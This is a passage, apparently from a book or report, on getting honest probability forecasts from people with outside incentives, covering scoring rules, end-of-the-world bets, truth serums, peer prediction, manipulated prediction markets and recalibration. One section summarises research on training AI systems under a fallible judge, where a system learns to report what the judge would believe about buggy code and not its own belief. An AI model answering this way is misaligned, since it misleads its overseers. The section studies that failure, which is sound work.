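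The single prediction also reveals very little about the forecaster's probability. He is judged only on which candidate he thinks more likely to win, so 51% and 99% count the same. An employer that needs accurate probabilities all year can add a payment for the standing forecast. The two incentives don't conflict, because an analyst who reports her honest probability also shows which outcome she thinks is more likely. But the payment makes her other reports informative again, and the employer will be tempted to check them for reversals when deciding on promotions. It could avoid this by hiding her revision history from the people who make that decision.

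## Rewards when the outcome comes late or never

An employer can pay its analyst for accuracy at the end of the year, when it knows whether the factory opened, but a government that asks an epidemiologist for the chance of a catastrophic pandemic by 2100 can't pay her for accuracy soon enough for the money to matter much.

At an interest rate of 5%, a payment due in 50 years is worth about 9% of the same payment today, so a delayed quadratic payment with k = 100 gives the same incentive as an immediate one with k = 9. If nothing else depended on the agent's report, she would still do best by being honest, because the delay shrinks every possible payment in the same proportion. But suppose each extra percentage point in her report earns her 0.2 units of goodwill now. She would exaggerate by ten points if the payment were immediate, but with the delay she does best by reporting 100% whatever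 she believes. The incentive is weaker still if the government might abandon the scheme before the payment is due.

The rule fails in a different way if a catastrophe would make the money worthless. She then cares only about the payment after a safe outcome, 100(1 − r²), which is highest when she reports zero. If money would keep a fraction w of its value after a catastrophe, her best report is wp/(wp + 1 − p). If she believes the probability is 20% and money would keep a tenth of its value, she would report 2.4%.

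### Paying the pessimist first

A bet can avoid this problem if the person who expects a catastrophe gets the money beforehand. Suppose an agent who gives catastrophe a 20% chance takes $100 now and repays a larger sum only if no catastrophe occurs. By her estimate, she has an 80% chance of repaying, so she breaks even at $125. Someone who gives it a 1% chance breaks even at about $101. Ignoring interest, agreeing to repay $120 would suggest a belief of at least 17%.

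But the bet is also a loan, and people differ in how much they will pay to have money sooner. The table shows the break-even repayment after ten years.

| Yearly interest the agent would pay on an ordinary loan | Belief of 1% | Belief of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $101 | $125 |
| 3% | $136 | $168 |
| 5% | $165 | $204 |
| 8% | $218 | $270 |

An impatient person who thinks catastrophe very unlikely will promise to repay up to $218, while a patient person who fears catastrophe will promise at most $168. The principal would need to know each person's interest rate to within a point or two to learn much about their beliefs from the repayment. If a bank will lend to the pessimist at 5%, she also has no financial reason to accept worse terms from anyone else, because she won't have to repay the bank after a catastrophe either.

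The person who pays first also risks not being repaid. If he could earn 5% a year elsewhere, then for every $100 he pays, he needs $163 after ten years from a borrower who is certain to repay, and $217 from one with a 25% chance of defaulting. His own estimate of the risk of catastrophe doesn't change these amounts, because a catastrophe would wipe out his other savings too. A borrower who puts that risk at 20% and faces the same 5% interest rate would promise at most $204, so they can't agree on terms if she has a 25% chance of defaulting. She could lock up the repayment as security, but then she would have less to spend before the catastrophe, which was her reason for betting.

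The economist Bryan Caplan made a bet of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI (Caplan, 2017). Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that does not share human aims ends the world before 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface at that point.

Doubling money in 13 years requires interest of about 5.5% a year after inflation. If Yudkowsky would have paid that much for an ordinary loan, his acceptance shows nothing about his belief. If he would have paid only 3%, his acceptance suggests he put the probability at 27% or higher. Caplan described the bet as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. Yudkowsky commented under the post that he had been trying to exploit Caplan's remarkable record of winning bets, and that the bet did not necessarily reflect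 a strong view of his own.

*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) announced that Greg Colburn had accepted the same terms: he gets $250 now and owes $500 at the start of 2030. That is interest of more than 19% a year, which is harder to explain as ordinary borrowing. But the sums are small, and someone who wants to warn the public about AI might gladly lose $250 for the attention.

### Predicting other forecasters

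A principal that can't wait for the outcome can pay for something it can observe now. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes splitting forecasters with good records into two separate groups and paying each forecaster according to how close her forecast is to the other group's median. If she expects the other group to work hard and reason well, her best guess at their median is also her best guess at the truth.

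Much depends on that expectation. In one of the paper's examples, three forecasters win a prize only if they give the same answer about how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these is an equilibrium, because nobody gains by being the only one to change her answer. 500 million is the only equilibrium if everyone knows that one of the three always does the serious modelling, and that such modelling would lead them all to the same figure.

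Karger and Monrad's team tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, less than four weeks ahead. The outcome group competed for prizes based on what actually happened. The reciprocal group competed to match a panel of 17 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. A control group entered a random draw. On a standardised scale where lower numbers mean smaller errors, the median forecaster scored −0.53 in the outcome group, −0.52 in the reciprocal group and −0.34 in the control group. When the researchers scored whole ranges instead of central estimates, the outcome group did slightly better than the reciprocal group.

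This shows that people will work to predict an accurate panel, but not that two groups can keep each other accurate, because the superforecasters were themselves competing to predict actual outcomes. A panel couldn't do that on a question that nobody will ever settle.

In a second study, in the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated American deaths from COVID-19 with and without each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Their median forecast for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, but the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, but deaths that year had passed 316,000 by the end of September. So the teams' agreement was poor evidence that their totals were right, and nobody can check their estimates of what each policy would have done. Of the 19 forecasters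 who completed a survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommended the method for threats to human survival, where feedback on accuracy comes slowly. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used it later that year. The organisers asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts for their own probabilities and for predictions of what the other participants would say. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% and the median expert put it at 6%, a gap that months of discussion did little to close.

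Reciprocal scoring can't show which group was right. A participant whose own estimate was 3% would do best by predicting 1% for the superforecasters and 6% for the experts. Asking for her own probability separately keeps it distinct from these predictions, but the payment gives her no direct reason to state it honestly.

If the organiser asks for only one number, a forecaster who thinks her colleagues share a bias has a reason to copy it. Suppose she believes the risk is 10% and expects the other group's median to be 2%, with a quadratic penalty for missing either the truth or the median. If she cares equally about the truth and the prize, she reports 6%. If the prize matters nine times as much, she reports 2.8%. A larger prize may encourage more effort, but it also moves her report closer to the median she expects.

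Karger and colleagues reply that a forecaster has little reason to expect bias from people with strong records. But those records come mostly from questions that resolved within a few years, and may be weak evidence of how well these people can forecast the next century. Karger and colleagues also argue that large teams will discover most private information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But a shared bias can affect how all 50 interpret the article.

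### Paying for surprisingly common answers

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, also uses predictions about other people, but it doesn't reward agreement. For a yes-or-no question, it works like this:

1. Each respondent gives her own answer and predicts what percentage of respondents will give each answer.
2. The organiser works out the actual share of each answer and the geometric mean of the predicted shares.
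3. Each answer scores the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share. An answer that is more common than people predicted gets a positive score.
4. The organiser also scores the predictions against the actual shares, using the logarithmic rule, so that respondents predict honestly.

Suppose a government asks a large group of experts whether the chance of a pandemic killing 100 million people by 2100 is above 10%. At first, every expert thinks the share of the group who would honestly say "yes" is equally likely to be 40% or 10%. Each then treats her own opinion as evidence about the others. An expert who believes the answer is "yes" thinks there is an 80% chance that the larger figure is right, and predicts that 34% will say "yes". An expert who believes the answer is "no" predicts 22%.

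| Actual share saying "yes" | Predicted share (geometric mean) | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 26% | +0.42 | −0.20 |
| 10% | 23% | −0.83 | +0.16 |

An expert who believes "yes" expects to score 0.17 by saying "yes" and −0.12 by saying "no". One who believes "no" expects to score 0.02 by saying "no" and −0.33 by saying "yes". Both do best by telling the truth, even though those who believe "yes" know they are in the minority. If the government rewarded the most popular answer instead, every expert would say "no". The serum reveals only whether each expert's probability is above or below 10%, so a more precise estimate would require more answer options.

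Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested the method by asking people which names and terms they recognised. A third of the items did not exist. In the first experiment, with 133 people, some respondents earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise, and some could win $25 for a high truth-serum score.

| Incentive | Share of invented items "recognised" |
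|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
| Payment for claiming recognition | 42% |
| Truth serum | 14% |
| Both | 14% |

Weaver and Prelec had told the truth-serum groups that the scoring rewarded honesty, so some people may have responded to being told this rather than to the payments. In a later experiment, 27 people received the payments with no explanation. They claimed to recognise 19% of the invented items. In an earlier experiment, the figure was 24% for people who earned a flat 25 cents per item whatever they answered, and 13% for people who received truth-serum payments with an explanation. The false claims of the 27 people given no explanation became less common as the survey went on, which suggests that they were learning from the payments.

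### Peer prediction and shared assumptions

In peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, each person reports only her own observation. The organiser converts it into a forecast of someone else's report and pays her according to that forecast's accuracy. Witkowski and Parkes (2012), in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, give the example of a camera with a 70% chance of being a good model. Buyers of a good model are satisfied 80% of the time, and buyers of a bad one 10% of the time. A satisfied buyer should think there is a 76% chance that another buyer is satisfied, and a dissatisfied buyer should put the chance at 34%. If others are honest, a dissatisfied buyer who claims to be satisfied has in effect forecast 76% while believing 34%. Under the quadratic payment with k = 100, this lowers her expected payment by 18 units.

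But there is also an equilibrium in which all buyers claim to be satisfied, whatever their experience, so the organiser learns nothing from their reports. With these numbers, buyers who agree to do this earn 94 units each, compared with an average of 80 if everyone is honest. A buyer who honestly reports dissatisfaction while the others claim to be satisfied earns 56.

Classical peer prediction requires everyone to start with the same probabilities and the organiser to know them. The truth serum works without the organiser knowing them, but it still assumes that respondents share them and that those who give the same answer make the same prediction. Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that like-minded people's predictions vary considerably in practice. Witkowski and Parkes remove the need for shared starting probabilities by asking each person for a prediction before and after she makes her observation,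 and inferring what she saw from the direction of the change. This could work for a camera buyer, but an expert on pandemics already has most of her information when the government first approaches her.

Even honest answers can leave experts' information uncombined. Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in Science*, describe three equally likely possibilities, of which one is true. One expert has ruled out the second and another has ruled out the third. Each honestly gives the first a 50% chance, though together they could have proved that the first was true.

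### When everyone wants to give the same answer

Suppose the pandemic experts all gain their colleagues' approval by saying "no". If the government pays $10 per unit of truth-serum score, an expert who believes "yes" expects to gain about $3 by being honest, provided she thinks the others will be honest too. She will tell the truth if approval is worth $2 to her, but not if it is worth $5. A large enough payment can outweigh a shared incentive, but only if the experts expect it to make the others honest too.

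If they don't, the payment may have no effect. Suppose 5% of experts say "yes" because they enjoy provoking people, the rest say "no" to fit in, and everybody predicts this split. Both answers are as common as people expected, so both score zero. An expert gains nothing from the serum by giving her real opinion, so she chooses her answer based on approval.

A lie can earn a positive score if people underestimate how many others will tell it. In the first recognition experiment, Weaver and Prelec also calculated truth-serum scores for the people they had paid only to claim recognition. For invented items, falsely claiming recognition scored 0.23 on average and honestly denying it 0.08. Among people who received both payments, a false claim scored −0.93. Weaver and Prelec had deliberately made honesty more profitable in that group, so their success shows that the serum can outweigh a modest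 shared incentive to lie. They didn't test it against loyalty or a threat to someone's career.

Reciprocal scoring and peer prediction have less protection, because both can reward matching what others say. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, show that this can produce a wrong answer even when nobody wants one. Asked which American state is closest to Africa, most people guess Florida. An expert who knows it is Maine may still say Florida if her pay depends on agreeing with others. Kong and Schoenebeck suggest asking experts for their own answer and for the answer a less informed person would give, and paying more for the expert knowledge. This requires experts to know what less informed people believe, and for a single question the organiser also has to know which kinds of information are more valuable.

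### Rewarding answers that only a fallible judge can check

A judge can also decide which answers to reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies this approach for training AI systems whose developers can't observe everything they ask about. In one example, an engineer trains a system to say whether computer code is correct. The system could learn to report its own best guess or to predict what the engineer would conclude. If the engineer judges every training example correctly, both ways of answering earn the full reward. They diverge when the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

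The paper assumes that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that the system is not mistaken about what it observes directly. It also assumes that the system is capable enough to choose the best answer for its goal even when conditions change. Friedl and colleagues prove two main results under these and some technical conditions:

- If the judge makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every fully capable system will report what the judge would believe.
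- If the judge is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation, training may still produce a system that reports what the judge would believe. This holds whenever the training method has no preference among systems that perform equally well.

The second theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't show that dishonesty is likely. It also doesn't rule out methods that use more than a system's answers, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using evidence about the system's internal workings as feedback.

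A scoring rule works with the goals the agent already has and rewards each report once the outcome is known. Friedl and colleagues instead want training to shape the system's goals so that it stays honest later, when nobody is rewarding or checking its answers. They also define an honest answer as the single value the system considers most likely, so a system that thinks there is a 60% chance of sunshine should say that it is sunny rather than report the 60%.

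The second difference affects how much a judge's mistakes matter. If the engineer mislabels a random 5% of programs, a system that thinks a program is probably correct still does best by saying so. If the developers instead asked for a probability and scored it against the same labels, a system that was certain the program was correct would report 95%. Predictable mistakes can distort a probability much more. Suppose the system believes there is a 30% chance of a bug, but the engineer finds only a third of such bugs and never reports one that isn't there. If a quadratic rule scores the system's report against the engineer's verdict, the system does best by reporting 10%.

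## Markets where others can bet against a biased forecast

If people can learn an event's outcome soon enough to settle bets, a principal can pay anyone who notices a biased forecast to correct it. In a prediction market, people trade a contract that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the chance is higher than the price expects to gain by buying, and someone who thinks it is lower expects to gain by selling. The principal reads the price as a probability and doesn't have to trust any particular trader.

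Suppose a board runs a market in contracts that pay $1 if a project succeeds. Traders who have studied the project value a contract at $0.60, but the project's manager wants approval and buys until the price reaches $0.70. Anyone who sells him a contract at that price collects $0.70 and has a 60% chance of paying out $1, so she gains $0.10 on average and he loses the same amount. If the other traders have enough money to sell 1,000 contracts at $0.70, holding the price there costs him $100 on average. If they can sell 100,000, it costs him $10,000.

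In markets built on the economist Robin Hanson's market scoring rule, each trader replaces the current forecast with her own and receives her score minus the score of the forecast she replaced. With the quadratic payment and k = 100, a trader who believes 60% expects to earn 1 unit by moving the forecast from 70% to 60%. The scores of the intermediate forecasts cancel out, so the sponsor pays only the difference between the last forecast's score and the first's. If the first forecast is 50%, the sponsor pays at most 25 units, however many people trade.

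A trader who can trade again later may earn more by hiding what she knows. In an example from *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018), people estimate a quantity from clues, each equally likely to be too high or too low by the same unknown amount. Two clues that differ reveal the answer, which lies halfway between them. An expert gets a clue on Sunday, the public gets one on Monday, and the expert gets another on Tuesday. If she reveals her first clue, there is a 50% chance that everyone will know the answer on Monday. If she keeps quiet, there is a 75% chance that she can announce it herself on Tuesday and collect the reward. Ban proposes paying less for later corrections, which restores the incentive to report honestly right away in most settings, but not in this extreme one.

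### How a manipulator could improve the price

*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a market in which one trader wants the price to be near a target that the other traders don't know. In the model, the average target has no effect on prices. If the manipulator is a project's manager, for example, and the other traders expect him to push the price up by 10 cents on average, they push it down by 10 cents. The price ends up too high when he pushes harder than they expected, and too low when he pushes less.

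They also found that greater uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate on average. Informed traders earn more when other people's trades move the price for reasons unrelated to the contract's value, so more people find it worthwhile to become informed.

The standard model that Hanson and Oprea adapted shows roughly how large this effect is. Suppose the contract's value typically differs from the public estimate by 20 cents, orders unrelated to its value typically total 5,000 contracts, and anyone who pays for research learns the true value. The table shows what happens as more people pay for research, and what they earn if manipulators double the unrelated orders to 10,000.

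| Informed traders | Typical error in the price | Expected profit each | Expected profit each with manipulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.1 cents | $500 | $1,000 |
| 2 | 11.5 cents | $236 | $471 |
| 3 | 10.0 cents | $144 | $289 |
| 4 | 8.9 cents | $100 | $200 |

If the research costs $210, three people will do it when there are manipulators in the market, rather than two, and the typical error falls from 11.5 cents to 10. If the number of informed traders were fixed, manipulation would not change the error, because those traders would double their bets to match.

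In *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson distinguishes the effect of a trade from the effect of a known threat. A manipulator's purchase does raise the price if others think he may know something and underestimate how much he wants to raise it. But when traders know that someone may be manipulating the price, they have more reason to do research and bet, which makes prices more accurate on average. He accepts that this depends on the theory's assumptions. Three of them are especially important:

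1. Some traders are informed, or could become so, and have enough money to bet against the manipulator.
2. Traders know that manipulation is possible.
3. They have time to do their research and trade before the principal uses the price.

### Laboratory tests

Early experiments supported Hanson's view. In 2006 Hanson, Oprea and David Porter gave some traders in a laboratory market an extra payment that depended on the median price, and found that these traders did not make prices less accurate. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Market Observers?*, some traders cared about the forecasts of observers who knew only the prices. These traders tried to mislead the observers, but the experimenters found no evidence that the observers' forecasts became less accurate. However, even without manipulators, prices in these markets only partially combined the traders' information, so there was less accuracy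 to lose.

Manipulators with more money did much more damage. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, found that well-funded traders whose only aim was manipulation could destroy a market's ability to produce informative prices. Forecasters with no experience of the game did worse than if they had ignored the market, because their forecasts tended to point away from the truth. We would expect this if the first assumption fails. Huang and Shoham, in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, analyse a manipulator who doesn't care about losses, and propose limiting how far a trade can move the price. This would also slow an honest trader who was correcting a large error.

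Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, tested what happens when people are unsure whether manipulators are present. Each of their 14 sessions had eight traders and four managers. A computer chose one of three equally likely states as the true one. It ruled out one false state for half the traders and the other false state for the rest, so together they had enough information to identify the true state. The traders then traded a contract on each state for two minutes. The managers saw the prices and voted on a policy. They each earned 400 units if the policy matched the true state and lost 400 if it didn't. They could also choose a safe option worth 100. In about half the markets, two traders would earn 1,000 units if the managers chose a particular wrong policy.

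| Market | How often prices identified the true state |
|---|---|
| No manipulators | Over 90% |
| Manipulators, and everyone knew | 75% |
| Manipulators, and the others knew only that there was a 50% chance of them | 68% |

Knowing about the manipulators may have helped traders resist them, but prices were still less accurate than in a market without manipulators. The managers also trusted prices too little. Following prices was better than choosing the safe option if prices were right more than 62.5% of the time, which they were in every condition. When managers suspected manipulators but there were none, they gave up 37% of what they could have earned from the right policy. When there were manipulators, managers earned less on average than if they had ignored the market and taken the safe option.

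The experiment tested Hanson and Oprea's argument under unfavorable conditions. Traders started with five contracts of each type and could not sell any they didn't own, which limited their bets against an inflated price. They also couldn't buy more information, so manipulation could not attract better-informed traders.

### A field experiment on 817 markets

In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tested how long a false price lasts outside the laboratory. They used Manifold, a website where people bet with a currency they could convert into donations to charity. In each of 817 markets, they chose at random whether to buy until the price rose by five percentage points, sell until it fell by five, or do nothing. This created a 10-point gap between the average prices in the first two groups. The gap was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6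 after 60.

Markets with more traders recovered faster. Those with at least the median number closed 33% of the gap in a week, while the others closed 17%. Markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting website, closed 47%, compared with 23% for the rest, though this difference could be due to chance. A second source of forecasts could help because traders often treat the price as evidence, and those who believe a false price have no reason to correct it.

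Traders also had little to gain from correcting these prices. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market that would have cost more than $2 to move by five points. In a market that started at 50%, a trader who reversed the price change from a $2 bet would have expected to gain only about 10 cents for charity, and might have waited months for it.

Rasooly and Rozzi later repeated the experiment in 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars. They moved prices by four points in each direction, at an average cost of about $16 per market. Prices appeared to recover faster, but a gap remained six days later. A trader who corrected an average push in a market at 50% would have earned about 60 cents. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that the same push might last longer in a very large market, because it would cost more to reverse and would look more like a trade by someone with information.

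Rasooly and Rozzi's results show that time alone does not correct a price, but they don't refute Hanson and Oprea. The experiment used secret bets small enough to look plausible, so traders had no particular reason to suspect manipulation. It measured the effect of individual trades, not whether a known threat of manipulation attracts better-informed traders. A board that wants to rely on a market should therefore worry most about a small one that few people watch.

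### Changing the outcome

Betting can also give people a reason to change the outcome. Suppose a foreman can delay a factory's opening past the end of the year, and the contract on its opening by then trades at a fair price of $0.60. If she sells 2,000 contracts and then causes the delay, she keeps $1,200. A scoring rule creates a similar incentive, since an adviser who reports 60% earns more if the project succeeds. But the board knows who its adviser is and chooses k, whereas in an open market the foreman can choose the size of her bet and may be able to hide her name.

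In April 2026 a weather sensor at Paris's Charles de Gaulle airport recorded a sudden rise in temperature that no other sensor in the city matched. An anonymous user of the betting website Polymarket had bet that the day's highest temperature would be 22°C, and won $21,398 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim) reports that users had won bets on unexpected spikes twice that month. The French weather service inspected the station and filed a complaint of tampering with the airport police (*France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets*, Insurance Journal, 2026). If someone did heat the sensor, changing that one measurement was enough to win the bet. A market that used the median of several stations would be harder to cheat.

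### Trading on secrets

Other traders already know the outcome, or help to decide it. The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information* alleges that the soldier, Gannon Ken Van Dyke, made more than $400,000 on Polymarket from secret information about the operation to capture the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Tupikova (2026), in *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*, puts his stake at $33,000. Prosecutors say he helped plan and carry out the operation (Fortune, 2026). Hallie Golden of the Associated Press describes a group of new accounts that made hundreds of thousands of dollars from well-timed bets on a ceasefire between the United States and Iran.

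Insiders' bets move the price towards the truth, which can help a principal who cares only about accuracy, but everyone else loses money to them. This drives away the informed traders whom a manipulator's losses would attract. Suppose the public evidence supports a probability of 60%, and 10% of orders come from insiders who already know the outcome. The rest are equally likely to be orders to buy or sell, whatever the outcome. Someone who sells to an unknown buyer should then put the chance of the event at 65%, because the buyer may be an insider. Someone who buys from an unknown seller should put it at 55%. Other traders will therefore sell only at 65 cents or more and buy only at 55 cents or less. A researcher who thinks the true chance is 63% can't profit from her work, so she has no reason to do it.

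### When prices choose the action

A board can use a decision market to choose between two projects. People bet on whether each project will succeed if the board chooses it, and the prices serve as forecasts. The board approves the project with the higher forecast and cancels all bets on the other, because nobody will find out how it would have done.

Suppose the current forecasts are 75% for project A and 40% for project B. The last trader believes the true chances are 80% and 70%, and doesn't care which project the board chooses. Under the market scoring rule with k = 100, she would expect to earn 0.25 units for correcting A's forecast and 9 units for correcting B's. If she is honest, the board chooses A and she expects to earn only 0.25 units. If she instead lowers A to 69% and raises B to 70%, the board chooses B and she expects to earn 9 units. She loses nothing on her false forecast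 for A, because the board cancels that bet. The board ends up with a 70% chance of success when it could have had 80%.

Choosing at random can remove this incentive if every project has some chance of selection. Suppose the board picks the project with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. It also divides each payment by the probability it had given to the chosen project, so that payments for the less likely project are ten times as large. The trader's expected payment is then

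q × (gain on A)/q + (1 − q) × (gain on B)/(1 − q) = gain on A + gain on B,

where q is the probability that the board chooses A. Since q cancels out, she can't earn more by influencing the choice. Honest forecasts earn her 9.25 units on average. Lowering A to 69% would turn her expected gain on A into a loss of 0.96 units and reduce the total to 8.04.

Both parts of the rule are necessary. If the board chose at random but didn't adjust the payments, she would expect about 1.1 units from honesty and 8 from lying. If the board gave one project no chance of being chosen, it could never test the forecast for that project, so there would be no payment to adjust.

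To get honest forecasts this way, the board must sometimes choose the worse project. With these numbers, it does so 10% of the time, and each time it lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points. If a success is worth $1 million, that costs $10,000 per decision on average. Choosing the worse project only 1% of the time would cut the cost to $1,000 but make the trader's possible gains and losses larger. Before the adjustment, her correction to B earns her 27 units if B succeeds and loses her 33 if it fails. With a 10% chance of selection, these become 270 and 330, and with a 1% chance they become 2,700 and 3,300. Her average payment stays the same, but she needs a much larger deposit, and a cautious trader may stay away.

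The board must also carry out the worse project when the draw selects it. A company might accept this for two versions of an advertisement, but a hospital could hardly accept it for a treatment it believed was more dangerous. If traders expect the board to overrule the draw, the last trader again has a reason to lie about A. Randomising also does not remove outside stakes, so a trader who would benefit from B's approval still has a reason to push up B's price.

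## Inferring the belief behind a biased report

A board that can't remove its adviser's outside incentive may have to correct her biased forecast. Suppose she reports a 70% chance that a project will succeed, and the board pays her the quadratic score with k = 100. If her outside benefit rises linearly by b units as her report goes from 0 to 1, her report equals her belief plus b/200. The board knows her report but not her belief or b. She may believe 70% and have nothing else to gain (b = 0), believe 60% with b = 20, or believe 50% with b = 40. She may also believe 80% and want the board to reject the project, with b = −20.

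Economists call this an identification problem because several combinations of the unknowns fit the evidence equally well. Asking her again under the same conditions won't help, since each of these advisers would repeat 70%. The board needs to change her incentives or find other evidence to compare with her report.

### Changing the incentive

The board could ask for the forecast twice and pay more for accuracy the second time. If she reports 0.70 at k = 100 and 0.65 at k = 200, then

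0.70 = p + b/200

0.65 = p + b/400.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.05 = b/400, so b is 20 and her belief is 0.60. Whenever the second payment is twice the first, her belief is twice the second report, minus the first report.

This calculation magnifies small errors. If each report is typically off by two percentage points because she rounds or hesitates, the board's estimate of her belief will typically be off by about 4.5 points. Quadrupling the payment instead of doubling it would reduce this to about 2.7 points. A third payment level would let the board test the formula, which predicts a report of 62.5% at k = 400.

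The formula gives the wrong answer if the outside benefit doesn't rise steadily with the report. The weather forecaster in the earlier example gains 4 units if the mayor books the banquet hall, which she does when he reports at least a 70% chance of rain. If he believes 60%, he reports 70% at both k = 100 and k = 200, because he loses only 1 or 2 units by exaggerating. The mayor would conclude from the two identical reports that he had no outside stake and believed 70%. He would report 60% only once k passed 400.

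A larger payment can do more than make the adviser more honest. It may persuade her to read the project's file, so that the two reports reflect different beliefs. If she dislikes risk, it may also push her report towards 50%, which the board could mistake for less exaggeration.

Hiding forecasters' names is another way to change their incentives. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters identifies economists by code numbers. Marinovic and colleagues quote the economist Dean Croushore, who wrote in 1993 that anonymity let participants give their real forecasts, even extreme ones, without pressure to conform. If he was right, comparing this survey with one that publishes names should show how publicity changes forecasts.

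Anonymous forecasts should be more spread out than named ones if named economists move towards the consensus to protect their reputations, and closer together if named economists exaggerate to stand out. Marinovic and colleagues found that the anonymous forecasts were more spread out, which on its own suggests that publicity makes economists cautious. But they had also estimated that the economists in *Business Week*'s survey gave their private information twice the weight that honest forecasters would. They therefore suggest that the anonymous economists may have exaggerated even more, which a wish for public attention can't easily explain.

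The comparison is weak evidence either way. Marinovic and colleagues did not match individual economists across the surveys, so the two groups may have had different information. Industry experts also say that forecasters often send the anonymous survey the same forecast they have prepared for publication. Changing it takes effort, and the survey's editor might notice the difference. Anonymous economists also get no credit or blame for their forecasts, so some may take less care, which could also make the forecasts more spread out.

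### Using past outcomes

A principal who has a long enough record of an agent's forecasts can correct a new one without knowing the agent's motive. Statisticians call this recalibration. If projects an adviser gave an 80% chance have succeeded 60% of the time, the board can treat her next 80% as 60%.

*Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared 169,163 forecasts from the channel's website with the weather in 42 places over 14 months. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated. But it rained on only 5.5% of the 4,930 occasions when the site gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day.

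On average, same-day forecasts overstated the chance of rain by 5 percentage points. Subtracting 5 points from every forecast would have been a poor correction, because the 20% forecasts would still have been far too high and the accurate 60% forecasts would have become too low. A good correction would also have depended on the season, since the average error was 9 points from April to September and only 3 points in the other months.

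Bickel and Kim, who consulted one of the channel's meteorologists, suggest that software caused this bias. The forecasters edited descriptions instead of editing probabilities directly. They might change "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", for example, and a program then made the smallest change to the underlying numbers that would fit. The program classed any probability below 30% as dry and seems to have treated all dry forecasts as nearly the same, which would explain why the bias was worst at low probabilities. A fear of complaints could also produce such a bias, since people who get wet without an umbrella may complain more than people who carry one for nothing. A viewer could have made the same correction in either case.

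But recalibration recovers the agent's belief only if her beliefs are calibrated. The board would correct a forecast of 80% to 60% whether the adviser was lying or sincerely overconfident. The board needs only the corrected figure to decide on the project, but it can't tell from that figure what she believed.

Few principals have as much data as weather researchers. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) compares three forecast providers using almost 13 million forecasts. If an adviser has said 80% for only ten projects and six succeeded, the estimate of 60% has a standard error of 15 points. The board would need about 600 projects to reduce that to 2 points. Her incentives must also have stayed the same, because a correction based on routine projects will be too small for a project that could decide her promotion.

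When a principal has too few forecasts at each probability, it can use the earlier test for herding and exaggeration, which looks for a correlation between forecasts and their errors. Ottaviani and Sørensen give a short proof that an honest agent's forecasts show no such correlation:

1. Let s be everything the agent knows, x the outcome and h her honest forecast, which is the average value of x given s. Her error is h − x.
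2. Once s is known, h is a fixed number and the average error is zero. The average of h(h − x) is therefore zero too.
3. This is true for every possible s, so it is also true on average over all her forecasts.

If her high forecasts tended to be too high, she could improve them by lowering them, so they couldn't have been her best estimates.

Suppose an adviser's research gives her calibrated beliefs of 20% for half of the projects and 80% for the rest. The table shows her average error, in percentage points, under four ways of reporting.

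| Reports | Average error on low forecasts | Average error on high forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: 20% and 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Exaggerated: 10% and 90% | −10 | +10 |
| Shaded towards 50%: 30% and 70% | +10 | −10 |
| Always 10 points too high: 30% and 90% | +10 | +10 |

In the last row, the error is the same for high and low forecasts, so it doesn't correlate with the forecast. The board should therefore also check the average error.

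An adviser can pass both checks while withholding information. If she said 50% for every project, her average error would be zero and her forecasts would never vary. The economist who says only "high" or "low" to protect her reputation also passes once the client translates her words into growth estimates.

Honest forecasters can also fail the test. A hospital planner may forecast more patients than she expects on average, because a shortage of beds is worse than a surplus. Marinovic and colleagues point out that the average of many honest forecasts also fails, because it stays too close to the public estimate. A principal that tested only the average could therefore wrongly accuse honest forecasters of herding.

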